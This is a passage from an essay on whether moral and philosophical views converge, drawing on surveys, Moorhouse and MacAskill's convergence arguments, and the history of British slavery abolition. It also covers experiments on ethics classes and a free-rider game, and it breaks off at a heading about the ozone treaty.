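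Chalmers argues that philosophers can nearly always reject a premise without serious consequences, whereas a mathematician who denies an axiom, or a chemist who denies a well-replicated observation, soon loses the support of colleagues. For example, one objection to utilitarianism is that it would permit a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save several others. A utilitarian can accept that conclusion, or move to a two-level theory on which surgeons should follow ordinary rules because those rules have the best results. The objection defeats a crude version of utilitarianism but not a more refined one. Over time, this process produces better theories and what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement".

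Chalmers considers seven deeper reasons why philosophy has not converged more and thinks each may be part of the answer. For example, once philosophers find a method that settles a question, the question tends to become part of a science, as happened with physics and psychology. Some disputes may be about words, some may have no true answer, and human minds may be badly suited to the rest. Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen think humans are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions. Chalmers sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve this, but adds that if they are right, enhanced humans or more intelligent artificial beings might still succeed.

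### The case for optimism

Stoljar argues in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophy's record on solving problems looks bad only because people confuse old topics with old problems. He counts a problem raised by René Descartes and another raised by David Hume as solved. Descartes argued that thought could not be physical because matter is nothing but extension in space. His argument failed when scientists and philosophers later concluded that matter is something that fills space. Hume argued that we have no reason to expect the future to resemble the past, but he assumed that evidence supports a conclusion only if it logically guarantees it. Hardly any philosopher now accepts that assumption.

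Stoljar argues that continuing disputes about the mind and induction don't rule out progress, because philosophers are now arguing about successors to the earlier problems. Similarly, a historian who explains the Second World War by the First has learned something, even though she can then ask what caused the First. Stoljar also denies that this progress is merely negative, because both problems consist of three claims that can't all be true, so any solution has to reject one of them.

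This is persuasive as history, but neither example comes from ethics, and sometimes what matters is the problem that replaced the old one. A society about to create digital minds gains little from knowing that Descartes's argument fails if it can't tell whether a particular program suffers. In 2020, 39% of respondents accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27% rejected it.

Another reason for hope, specific to ethics, is that the subject may still be young. Parfit (1984), in *How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning*, argued that people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960, making it the youngest and least advanced subject of its kind. If so, its past failure to converge is weak evidence about its future. The two surveys are slight evidence against this hope, since they found almost no convergence on ethical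 theory over eleven years, nearly a fifth of the time from 1960 to 2020. But ethics could easily need longer than that, and we can't tell from its youth whether it is converging slowly or has no answers to converge on.

### Agreement is not the same as progress

A profession could come to agree without getting closer to the truth, because of fashion or because a few powerful departments train most of its members. Agreement among specialists can also be hard to interpret. In the surveys, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion who took a side believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Expertise might have led the specialists to belief, but believers may also be more likely to choose the specialism.

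Progress can also occur without agreement. Chalmers thinks philosophers now understand far better which views are available and the drawbacks of each, and have ruled out many specific theories. He also thinks an individual can know an answer that most colleagues reject. But disagreement undermines collective knowledge. If experts are seriously divided, neither they as a group nor the society that relies on them knows the answer, even if one of them has found it.

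The loss of collective knowledge is serious for the long-run future. Suppose one of eight competing theories of digital suffering is correct and its author has excellent arguments. A legislature that can't follow the arguments has no good way to tell which author to trust. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that philosophers themselves seem to be in an odd position, because they divide their work into small technical problems, as scientists do, yet many of them doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical question by trusting an expert. Dividing the work this way makes sense only if they can rely on one another's findings.

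### Are the world's values converging?

The general public might converge even if philosophers don't. The World Values Survey has tracked views on religion, family, politics and morality in many countries since 1981. As societies industrialise and then move into knowledge-based work, people tend to value tradition and survival less, and secular reasoning and self-expression more. Most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago.

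But countries can move in a similar direction without becoming more alike. Between 1981 and 2022, 406,185 people took part in the survey in the 76 countries it covered at least twice, and 40 questions about values appeared in all seven rounds. One measure of divergence is the standard deviation of countries' average answers to a question, which shows how widely those averages are spread. By this measure, countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. The share of Australians who named obedience fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%.

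The main change is a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world on tolerance and personal freedom. The gap may have stopped growing, because in a fixed group of 33 countries, values moved further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s but not clearly further in the 2010s. The 40 questions are the ones that happened to be in every round, so they are not a balanced sample of moral issues.

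Some of the divergence could be temporary. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them grew by half, but Hong Kong may simply be about twenty years behind. Pakistan's growing support for obedience is harder to explain this way. Wealth doesn't seem to lead every country to the same values either. In Europe, richer countries had values further from the global middle, but there was no clear link in Asia or Africa. Over time, countries' values have also grown more like their neighbours'.

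### Would more reflection bring people together?

Surveys record what people think now, and most people have reflected very little. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good, and be motivated to act on it, if no early lock-in or other obstacle prevented them. They would have to be motivated to do whatever is best. Someone who would keep fighting poverty just as before after learning that another cause was more important wants to help the poor, but lacks this motivation. If such convergence were likely, politics would hardly matter, because even a dictator would probably reach the right view and act on it. A surprising number of people who read early drafts of the essay believed this.

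Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful. They first note that people with very different moral views all value health, wealth and autonomy, but largely because these help with almost any goal. Like the present agreement between theories of wellbeing, this agreement may not last once a civilisation has plenty of these goods and must decide what to do with them.

People also have practical reasons to conform, and outward conformity can eventually change what they believe. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government pressured it intensely. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If agreement depends on such pressure, it may not last once the pressure stops.

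Longer reflection could also leave people's moral views further apart. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go, but over a hundred miles a small difference in direction will separate them widely. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. In a purely random walk, the typical distance between two walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. Technology could lengthen the walk enormously, since people might alter their own minds or consult AI advisers with different training.

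A random walk need not carry people far apart if good arguments pull them all in the same direction. Suppose people start at the truth and each step has a random component with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 steps with no pull, they will typically be about 100 units from the truth. If each step also removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the truth, they will typically stay within a few units of it, however long they walk. So the random walk can't show that reflection drives people apart unless we already know that the pull is weak or absent. The philosophers in the surveys are mild evidence that it is weak, since many of them have reflected for decades and still disagree. But they have limited time and ability, and a weak pull could still outweigh the random steps over a much longer walk.

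### Is past moral progress a reason for hope?

Prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the status of women have improved greatly over the last few centuries. If growing wisdom caused this, the progress might continue. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that we are products of the same history, so we would probably approve of its results whatever they were. Liberal values might instead have spread because of one contingent wave of change. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. Another possibility is that liberal values suit an economy that needs educated workers, in which case they could weaken once human labour no longer has economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values because doing so made trade easier and war less likely.

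None of these explanations shows that liberal values are wrong, because a lucky accident can leave people with true beliefs. But they do remove the reason to expect the next change to be an improvement as well. Researchers can test the explanations against history, where the causes of reforms such as the abolition of slavery have been studied most.

Progress is also easier to notice than decline. A total utilitarian might see the fall in family size as an enormous loss. If fertility in the United States had never dropped below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people. Other utilitarians would dispute this example, but by the standards of any moral view, the world has probably become worse in some respect.

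Even a reliable mechanism of progress might not work on the questions that remain. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter some 200 million of them every day. Digital minds could be designed never to complain, and people who will never exist can't object to not being created. This seems the most important of the historical arguments, because it identifies the causes of past success and explains why they would be missing in these cases. Still, argument may change some views even when those affected can't speak for themselves. In 2020, 51% of philosophers rejected a purely human-centred environmental ethics and 65% accepted that some fish are conscious. But following arguments is a philosopher's job, so other people may be less easily moved by them.

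### Would richer people be more altruistic?

Convergence also requires motivation, and wealth might help supply it. Most people soon run out of very valuable ways to spend money on themselves, but the good they can do for others runs out much more slowly. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 100 × ln(x) + y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes, both in thousands of dollars a year. They will spend the first $100,000 on themselves and everything after that on the causes, so they give nothing if their income is $100,000 and 99.99% of it if their income is $1 billion.

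Actual billionaires don't behave like this. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and give away about $50 billion, or 6%. This comparison somewhat understates their generosity, because they reinvest most of their income and giving is a larger share of what they spend. More fundamentally, selfish desires need not run out. Someone might value twice as many years of bliss twice as much, or want to own more galaxies than a rival. And a person who spends a fortune on moral causes may have chosen the wrong ones.

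Patience could favour altruists too. People who care about the distant future will tend to save more, so they may eventually own most of the world's resources. But this would take a long time, and the most important decisions may come first. The process also favours anyone who is patient, which may include fanatics and some egoists.

### If there are moral truths

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma about whether moral realism is true. If it is, they think convergence is more likely, because everyone would be looking for the same thing. But the moral truth might be alien to us. It might require people to give up most of what they care about, or to fill the universe with minds quite unlike their own.

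Whether people would act on such a discovery depends partly on how moral belief relates to motivation. Internalists think judging an act to be wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. Externalists think someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and not care. If internalism is true, people may avoid arguments that would change what they want, as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If externalism is true, they may accept the arguments and carry on as before. Philosophers were almost evenly divided in 2020, with 41% for internalism and 39% for externalism, so the argument has to consider both possibilities.

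A realist can question whether the truth would be so alien. Our evidence about morality consists largely of considered judgements, such as the judgement that cruelty is wrong. If these were wildly mistaken, it is hard to see how anyone could discover the truth. This limits how strange the truth can be, but perhaps not by much. Physics also began with ordinary observations and reached strange conclusions. Total utilitarianism begins with the idea that everyone's wellbeing counts, yet it recommends giving up a wonderful civilisation for a tiny chance of a vast one.

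Moral truths might also motivate people to act on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss the possibility that certain experiences are good and that we perceive their goodness directly when we have them, much as we can hardly be in agony without believing that we are. Beings with very different starting points would then be drawn towards the same experiences. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this view has some merit but that nobody should be confident in it. The best experiences might also be available only to minds very different from ours, in which case people would have no selfish reason to create them.

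Avoiding the truth may be harder for a society than for an individual, because children would grow up with arguments their parents had refused to hear. And people who won't make a sacrifice alone may vote for a law that makes everyone share it. If a society believes the truth and still fails to act on it, it has solved its philosophical problem but lacks the motivation and institutions to act. To that extent, the realist half of the dilemma is a reason to think that philosophy is not the bottleneck.

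### If there are none

If antirealism is true, there is no independent standard for people to converge on. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on what a person wants. On the simplest version, an outcome is better if I prefer it. People prefer different things, so society can't converge on what they all prefer. On a more sophisticated version, an outcome is better if I would prefer it after ideal reflection. That may differ from what I prefer now, so I have something to discover, but you might not discover the same thing.

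People could agree if there were one correct way to reflect, but someone who doubts that there are objective moral facts has little reason to believe in an objectively correct method for reaching moral views. If everyone chooses their own method, each person must decide how much to trust intuition, which inconsistencies to remove and how far they are willing to change. Even two people who become classical utilitarians could still disagree about what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which of countless possible experiences are best. If they had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, their chance of agreeing on all 20 would be only 12%.

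Shared human nature might narrow these differences. All humans could, for instance, come to favour whatever brain states are most attractive to the minds that have them. But people already value some experiences they don't find attractive, such as exhausting exercise and sad films. Some people expect that after reflection they would want everyone to get what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this would help, but doubt that people can predict their own future views that well. They compare such people to a six-year-old who is certain of staying best friends with a classmate forever.

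The argument is weaker against other forms of antirealism and against less demanding values. About 21% of philosophers in 2020 favoured constructivism, the view that moral truths come from a procedure such as agreement among rational people. If the same procedure applies to everyone, everyone could reach the same answers. A subjectivist with less demanding values may not need convergence, because many futures that other people choose will be good enough. The antirealist half of the dilemma is therefore strong only for people who, after reflection, would still want the universe used in a very specific way.

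It also changes what philosophy can contribute. Each person could still make progress by working out what they would want after reflection, but this might clarify conflicts between people without resolving them. Society would then need ways to bargain and share.

### Acting without knowing who will agree

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it makes sense to act mainly on the assumption that broad convergence is possible, even if it isn't likely. They use an example to argue against the alternative, which is to expect no convergence and gain as much power as possible for your own values. Suppose you have a billionth of the world's power and, without convergence, the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you controlled everything. A spectacular career that multiplied your power by a hundred would raise that fraction to a millionth. If beings with very different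 starting points would converge, the future is already worth far more, and an ordinary career could probably improve it by more than one part in a million.

They place more hope in partial convergence. A minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, might reach the right view and then trade with everyone else for the resources to act on it. This would require much less agreement than universal convergence, but it would work only if power were spread widely enough to include such people and if institutions let them make and enforce their bargains.

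## Have moral arguments changed what societies do?

A minority with the right moral view could also try to persuade everyone else, and history gives some evidence of how well that works. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill and his fellow philosophers Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that every generation has committed terrible wrongs because of false moral views. They accept that slavery, the subjection of women and the Holocaust also served people in power, but think that common beliefs about which groups deserve concern made these wrongs possible. They also think philosophers have changed history, citing John Locke's influence on the American Revolution, John Stuart Mill's on the campaign for women's suffrage, Karl Marx's on socialism and communism, and Peter Singer's on the animal rights movement. Yet they estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05% of its income on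 asking what people ought to do.

The list shows that philosophers can have influence, but not that their influence is usually good. Few people would count every government that claimed to follow Marx as an example of moral progress.

Critics reply that people regularly do what they know to be wrong. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka issued an edict against slaughtering or sacrificing animals in his domain, but people went on killing them for thousands of years. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, argued for giving all men the vote but left out women because he feared that ridicule would defeat the proposal. He also wrote essays against punishing sodomy but never published them. On this view, blaming past atrocities on ignorance is comforting because it suggests that we, who know better, won't commit our own.

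The essays that Bentham left unpublished could hardly have changed the law, so they are a poor test of whether published arguments can. But they do show that he expected public opinion to limit what an argument could achieve.

A middle position is that economic and social circumstances limit which moral views a society can act on, but moral ideas influence what it does within those limits. Philosophers can then influence history when the circumstances are right. Duelling may be an example. A review in The New York Review of Books of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's work on honour suggests that old arguments against duelling gained new force when social classes and public opinion changed. The opposing view is that economic conditions determine everything and moral beliefs merely follow. A case in which a society's moral beliefs conflicted with its economic interests would help us choose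 between these views. Historians have long argued about whether Britain's abolition of slavery was such a case.

### Condemning slavery without opposing it

Opposition to slavery did not require a moral discovery. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that nearly every moral and religious tradition has described slavery as in some way against nature. People then found reasons to allow it, such as the argument that captives in a just war owed their captors their lives, so slavery was a merciful substitute for death. By the middle of the eighteenth century, many Europeans found this argument ridiculous. According to the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, most Britons already thought slavery immoral by then, but hardly anyone in Britain was campaigning against it before the early 1780s.

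Brown thinks this gap between belief and action is normal, and that historians should be more surprised when people do act. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he walks past homeless people on his way to work, thinks it shouldn't be this way, and then gets on with his day. He also eats a lot of meat, although he thinks doing so is ethically indefensible. He imagines people in 200 years assuming that today's meat-eaters can't have understood what they were doing, but he said that "we know exactly what we're doing."

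His account concerns people who were neither slaves nor slaveholders. Enslaved people had always resisted by escaping, rebelling and founding free communities, but the people who benefited from slavery had never formed a movement to abolish it everywhere.

### Why a movement began in the 1780s

The American Revolution gave people on both sides a political reason to argue about slavery. When the colonists resisted taxes imposed by the British Parliament, they gained little by claiming the rights of Englishmen, because Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution. So they appealed to natural rights instead. Quaker campaigners asked why enslaved Africans did not have the same rights, and British writers called the colonists hypocrites. The colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves.

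Brown told 80,000 Hours that neither side in this quarrel meant to abolish anything, but that the quarrel changed how people saw slavery. They had accepted it as the way the world worked, but came to see it as something that particular people had chosen and deserved blame for. Anyone who opposed it could now claim some virtue. After Britain lost the war, part of its elite also began to ask what had gone wrong with the empire.

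Natural rights had been a familiar idea for centuries without leading to an antislavery movement, so the idea was clearly not enough by itself. But it still mattered, because nobody could have accused the colonists of hypocrisy if they had not claimed to believe in natural rights.

The movement also needed organisers, and these came from the Quakers, a Protestant group with no clergy who could silence dissenters. Many Quakers owned slaves, but from the 1680s some Quakers argued that this conflicted with their commitments to peace, simplicity and humility, and by the 1770s the group was requiring members to own none. At first they wanted only to purify their own community. Anthony Benezet, an American Quaker, took the argument to the general public in pamphlets and books that other antislavery writers copied for two decades.

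Self-interest strongly affected which Quakers listened to arguments against slavery. In Pennsylvania and the other northern colonies, enslaved people were usually 5% to 10% of the population, and free workers did the same jobs. In Barbados, the whole economy depended on slave-grown sugar. A few Quakers there objected to slavery too, but the others soon silenced them. Quakers in London, who had little to lose, readily agreed that slaveholding was wrong, but for some time they refused to lobby Parliament because they wanted to avoid controversy. These communities provide something close to a natural experiment because they shared a religion and heard similar arguments but had different amounts at stake.

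### From petitions to laws

In 1787 a committee in London began to coordinate a national campaign against the slave trade. Quakers and other Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) provided nearly all the money and organisation. Members of the Church of England, such as Thomas Clarkson and William Wilberforce, led the campaign in public because they seemed less threatening to the ruling class. The campaigners attacked the trade rather than slavery itself, expecting slavery to decline without new captives.

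British campaigners against the slave trade quickly won over the public. Kaufmann and Pape count 102 petitions to Parliament in 1788, and 519 in 1791 and 1792. The later petitions had about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of all adult men and more than the number of people who had elected that Parliament. The House of Commons passed bills against the trade in 1792 and 1793, but the House of Lords shelved them. The French Revolution then frightened conservatives into opposing reform of every kind, and the campaign made little progress for more than a decade.

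The change came from events that had little to do with slavery. When the prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806, a new government took office under Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox, who had both long supported abolition. It lasted only about a year, and abolition was one of the few things its members could agree on. Wilberforce had only about thirty committed supporters in the Commons. The other votes came from politicians who wanted to seem responsive to the public and found abolition easier to concede than votes for the middle class or equal rights for Catholics. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807.

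Slavery did not decline as the campaigners had hoped. They next asked for a register of slaves to prevent smuggling, then kinder treatment, then gradual emancipation, and eventually immediate emancipation. The slaveholders had allies in the Tory governments of the 1820s and helped write the rules meant to restrain them. Then the Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote, again for other reasons, and Dissenters became roughly 21% of the electorate. Parliament passed an emancipation act the following year.

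The act applied to more than 800,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), and the government paid their owners £20 million, about 5% of GDP. Many members of the elite disliked slavery but feared what might happen to their own property if Parliament could confiscate someone else's. So the campaigners also faced a moral belief in the sanctity of property, and they succeeded through compensation rather than by refuting that belief.

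Brown thinks such a movement was very unlikely to arise, but that once it existed it was far more likely to win eventually. For nearly fifty years, campaigners always had a bill ready and a sympathetic public, so they could use whatever opportunities politics gave them. If he is right, moral conviction sustained the demand for the reforms until someone could meet it, but did not determine when they came.

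### Was abolition good for business?

The best-known rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery had helped to pay for the Industrial Revolution. He argued that the West Indian colonies then became less profitable, which gave British industrialists, who now favoured free markets, good reason to end slavery. If he was right, the moral arguments may have changed very little.

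The historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was thriving when Britain attacked it. Figures that Kaufmann and Pape take from Drescher and other historians support this. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% between 1803 and 1807. British ships were carrying just over half of the captives who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies.

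Most historians now reject Williams's claim that abolition followed a decline in profits. The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that the other half of Williams's thesis, about free-market ideology, has lasted better. Brown also accepts that some local interests had weakened, as in Barbados, and that there were strategic reasons for the 1807 ban. He thinks historians still need to work out how abolition was connected with industrialisation. But he knows of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

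Martins (2026), in *Capital and Coercion*, studied how slaveholding households behaved after Britain's ban on the slave trade cut the supply of captives and raised their price. Large estates may have earned a good return from slave labour, but small and middling households seem to have held on to slaves mainly as a store of wealth and as collateral. Slavery could therefore survive long after it stopped being an efficient way to produce sugar, so it seems unwise to assume that economic development alone would have ended it.

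### What did it cost Britain?

The 1807 ban applied only to British subjects and territory, so Britain spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave traders. The navy captured about 1,600 ships carrying about 150,000 captives, but traders still took an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. The trade fell most after 1850, when Brazil began to enforce its own ban. By then, Britain had been seizing Brazilian ships for five years. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, also stresses the treaties that Britain and other countries signed and the courts that enforced them.

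Brown's stronger claim, that no country abolished slavery without the example or pressure of the British Empire, goes too far. Haiti's slaves freed themselves in a revolution, and Denmark banned its slave trade before Britain did. But without British power, the trade would probably have lasted much longer.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, in its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, and that the campaign cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

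The historian Alan Lester objects to how admirers of the navy have used this estimate. Only 0.05% of national income went on suppressing the trade. Compensation to slaveholders accounts for another 0.09%, and nearly all the rest is money Britain would have made by continuing to trade in slaves and import what they grew. Britain spent a smaller share of its income on suppression and compensation combined than modern donors spend on aid.

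The right figure depends on the question. Lester is right that the larger figure is a bad measure of British virtue, because someone who stops robbing his neighbours should not get credit for generosity equal to the value of what he would have stolen. But it is a reasonable measure of how far Britain acted against its economic interests, which is what matters for testing Williams's explanation.

Votes in Parliament are more direct evidence of motive. The patrols were controversial because they cost so much, and some members tried to end them. Marginal Revolution reports that the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied these votes and found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for the patrols. Some of this support may not have come from conviction, since by the 1840s British prestige had become tied to the cause and governments had Dissenting voters to please.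 But governments had to consider those voters only because the voters themselves cared about the issue.

### What kind of argument worked?

Moral beliefs may have driven abolition without good philosophy driving it. A modern philosopher would probably argue that everyone has a right to liberty, which slavery violates. Most Britons already accepted that argument, but it had not moved them to act. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the committed abolitionists had more parochial motives. These abolitionists believed that God would punish England for tolerating slavery, and took the loss of the American colonies as a sign that the punishment had begun. Clarkson preached that the country had to choose between reform and ruin. Dissenters also saw the planters as allies of the aristocracy and the established church, which barred them from universities and many public offices.

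The abolitionists' views weren't especially enlightened by modern standards either. According to Brown, almost everyone on the European side still believed in racial inferiority, and the campaigners did not ask enslaved people what they wanted. Nearly all the campaigners expected freed people to keep working much as before. Brown adds that mixed motives don't make people insincere. Clarkson, for example, wanted to make a name for himself and was also horrified by slavery.

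This complicates Bykvist, Ord and MacAskill's case. Abolition is good evidence that moral and religious convictions can lead a powerful state to act against its economic interests. It is weaker evidence that such convictions gain influence by being well justified, since the most motivating belief seems to have been one that many modern supporters of abolition would reject. A false belief with the same emotional and political appeal might have had just as much influence.

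### Did MacAskill draw the right lesson?

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses abolition to argue that moral change is contingent, meaning it could easily have gone differently. He gives much of the credit for abolition to a small group of activists, especially Benjamin Lay, a Quaker whose contemporaries mocked his theatrical protests against slaveholders. MacAskill recommends that people who want moral progress be willing to seem as strange as Lay did.

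Wyman-McCarthy broadly accepts this account but notes that MacAskill stresses the activists' choices, while Brown, on whom he relies heavily, stresses how unusual the moment was. The two views suggest different strategies. If the moment mattered most, a modern reformer should prepare for a crisis and act quickly when it comes, and a lifetime of protest like Lay's might achieve little without one. Wyman-McCarthy also asks whether MacAskill could learn more about tactics from newer research, which describes several overlapping movements of Black and White activists rather than a single campaign.

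Eric Schliesser, a philosopher who writes for the blog Crooked Timber, is much harsher. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), he complains that MacAskill explains the end of slavery by moral change and neglects revolution, war and the payments that bought out slaveowners. MacAskill celebrates Lay but does not mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian Revolution, or Abraham Lincoln. Schliesser sees this as part of a general lack of interest in institutions and in the violence sometimes needed to change them.

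MacAskill had partly answered this in the book, where he says that a full account would cover the resistance of enslaved people and that he is looking only at what is hard to explain. It is easy to understand why enslaved people wanted to be free, but puzzling that people who profited from slavery turned against it. This focus is fair for studying whether abolition was inevitable, but it could mislead someone trying to learn how reforms succeed, because the least surprising causes may also be the most powerful. Someone who read only about Lay might put too much effort into persuasion and too little into votes, money and enforcement, all of which abolition needed.

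### Anderson on protest and moral bias

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson agrees that people's moral beliefs about slavery changed, but thinks argument alone did little to change them. She finds that white American abolitionists' arguments failed to persuade most defenders of slavery. Abolitionists appealed to principles such as the Golden Rule and the equality of all people before God. Slaveholders accepted these principles but denied that they ruled out slavery. Abolitionists also asked them to imagine being slaves themselves, but this worked no better.

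A more systematic method is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. It did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, because both sides shared many authoritarian, biblical and racist assumptions, and a slaveholder's beliefs could be consistent. Chalmers similarly explains that philosophers so rarely settle anything because they can reject the premises of each other's arguments, but slaveholders also stood to lose a fortune if they accepted the premises.

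Anderson's remedy comes from pragmatism, which treats moral principles as hypotheses to test in practice. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she compares moral inquiry to scientific inquiry, with "experiments in living" in place of laboratory work. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she argues that these experiments are more likely to correct systematic bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret them. Emancipation was one such experiment. Freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States disputed their former masters' idea of free labour, and so helped decide what freedom would involve.

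Protest and resistance matter in this account because they make powerful people confront claims they could otherwise ignore. One of Anderson's examples, retold in the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, is John Newton, a deeply religious man who worked in the slave trade without moral scruples. He came to look back on the trade with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it, so the movement seems to have produced his conviction.

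Critics say that Anderson draws a general law from very few cases. Britain's abolition of the trade only partly fits her account. Enslaved people's resistance contributed, but most of the 390,000 signatures came from people whom slavery did not directly harm. Mass resistance by the victims also can't be the only thing that corrects moral bias, since many countries have laws, though often weak ones, to protect children and animals. Her critics add that reasoned argument has an advantage over protest because it tends to help true views more than false ones, while a crowd can be just as passionate about a bad cause.

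Anderson's claim is more convincing if it is about how hard people resist a conclusion that would require them to give up a great deal. Quakers in Barbados resisted a conclusion that Quakers in London accepted easily. A moral argument may therefore mainly persuade people who have little at stake, and they still need some way to make everyone else comply.

### An experiment with students

Historians can't test what would have happened in the eighteenth century without the abolitionists, but researchers can test whether moral arguments change behaviour on a smaller scale. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided about 1,300 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group studied the ethics of eating meat and the other studied charitable giving. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video,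 and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic with a teaching assistant.

The researchers used 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students, rather than relying on what students said they ate. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. Students in the first group were also more likely to agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical (43%, compared with 29% in the second).

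The same team later taught similar material to 730 more students and reported a similar result in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases among students who had taken the class and did not change in a comparison group. This study is a weaker test than the first because it had receipts for only 113 of the students it taught and compared them with students who had not taken the class, but it makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke.

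These changes in behaviour after about an hour of discussion are evidence against the view that moral arguments have no effect, but they are modest. Most of the meals that had contained meat still did, and the students might have eaten more meat off campus. The first study can't show whether the article, the video or the discussion caused the change. A student who chooses a bean burrito gives up very little, whereas abolition required a government to overrule people who stood to lose much of their wealth.

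### What a single case can show

Ashoka's edict and the long history of ineffective objections to slavery show that correct moral beliefs are not enough to bring about reform, even when an emperor holds them. To show that such beliefs are also unnecessary, one would need a similar reform that happened without them. The closest case may be the northern United States before the Civil War, where many people opposed slavery mainly because they feared that rich slaveholders would buy up the best land. But these northerners were in a coalition with committed abolitionists, and the coalition's success doesn't show what either group would have achieved alone.

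For centuries, people condemned slavery and did nothing about it. The product model of philosophy and politics predicts this, so it isn't evidence against philosophy's importance. It does suggest that by 1787, better organisation and a wider franchise would have helped Britain more than further proof that slavery was wrong.

Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain because it was the most extreme example they could find, so it can show that costly moral action is possible but not how often moral campaigns succeed. Comparisons within the case are more informative. The arguments were much the same in Pennsylvania as in Barbados, and in 1792 as in 1807, but who stood to lose and who held power differed. In the votes on the naval patrols, however, members of Parliament faced the same choice at the same time, and they voted differently because of their principles.

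## Can political institutions act on what people already agree on?

Parliament could end Britain's own slave trade with a single vote, but stopping other countries' traders took decades of treaties and naval patrols. Even when people agree on what should happen, politics can fail in at least three ways. Countries may all want the same result, but each may gain by leaving the others to do the work. The beings who suffer the harm may have no say in the decision. Or a government may make a promise that its successors have no reason to keep.

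### When nobody gains by moving first

Suppose two countries share an atmosphere. Cutting pollution costs a country 3 and gives each country a benefit of 2.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| A does not cut | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Both countries prefer two cuts to none, so they agree about the goal. But each does better by 1 if it doesn't cut, whatever the other does, so neither will cut if each acts only in its own interest.

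One solution is to make cutting cheaper. If it costs 1 instead of 3, each country gains by cutting even if the other does nothing. Another solution is to punish free riders. If a country that cuts can impose a penalty of 2 on one that doesn't, free riding yields 0 and cutting together yields 1. Each country will then cut if it expects the other to, although neither wants to cut alone.

A change in values could also lead A to cut pollution. If A cares at least half as much about B's benefit as about its own, cutting is worthwhile for A without a treaty. So moral progress can sometimes make up for weak institutions, but it has to make people care more about outsiders, which is harder than getting them to agree that pollution is bad.

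### Why the ozone treaty worked better than the climate treaties

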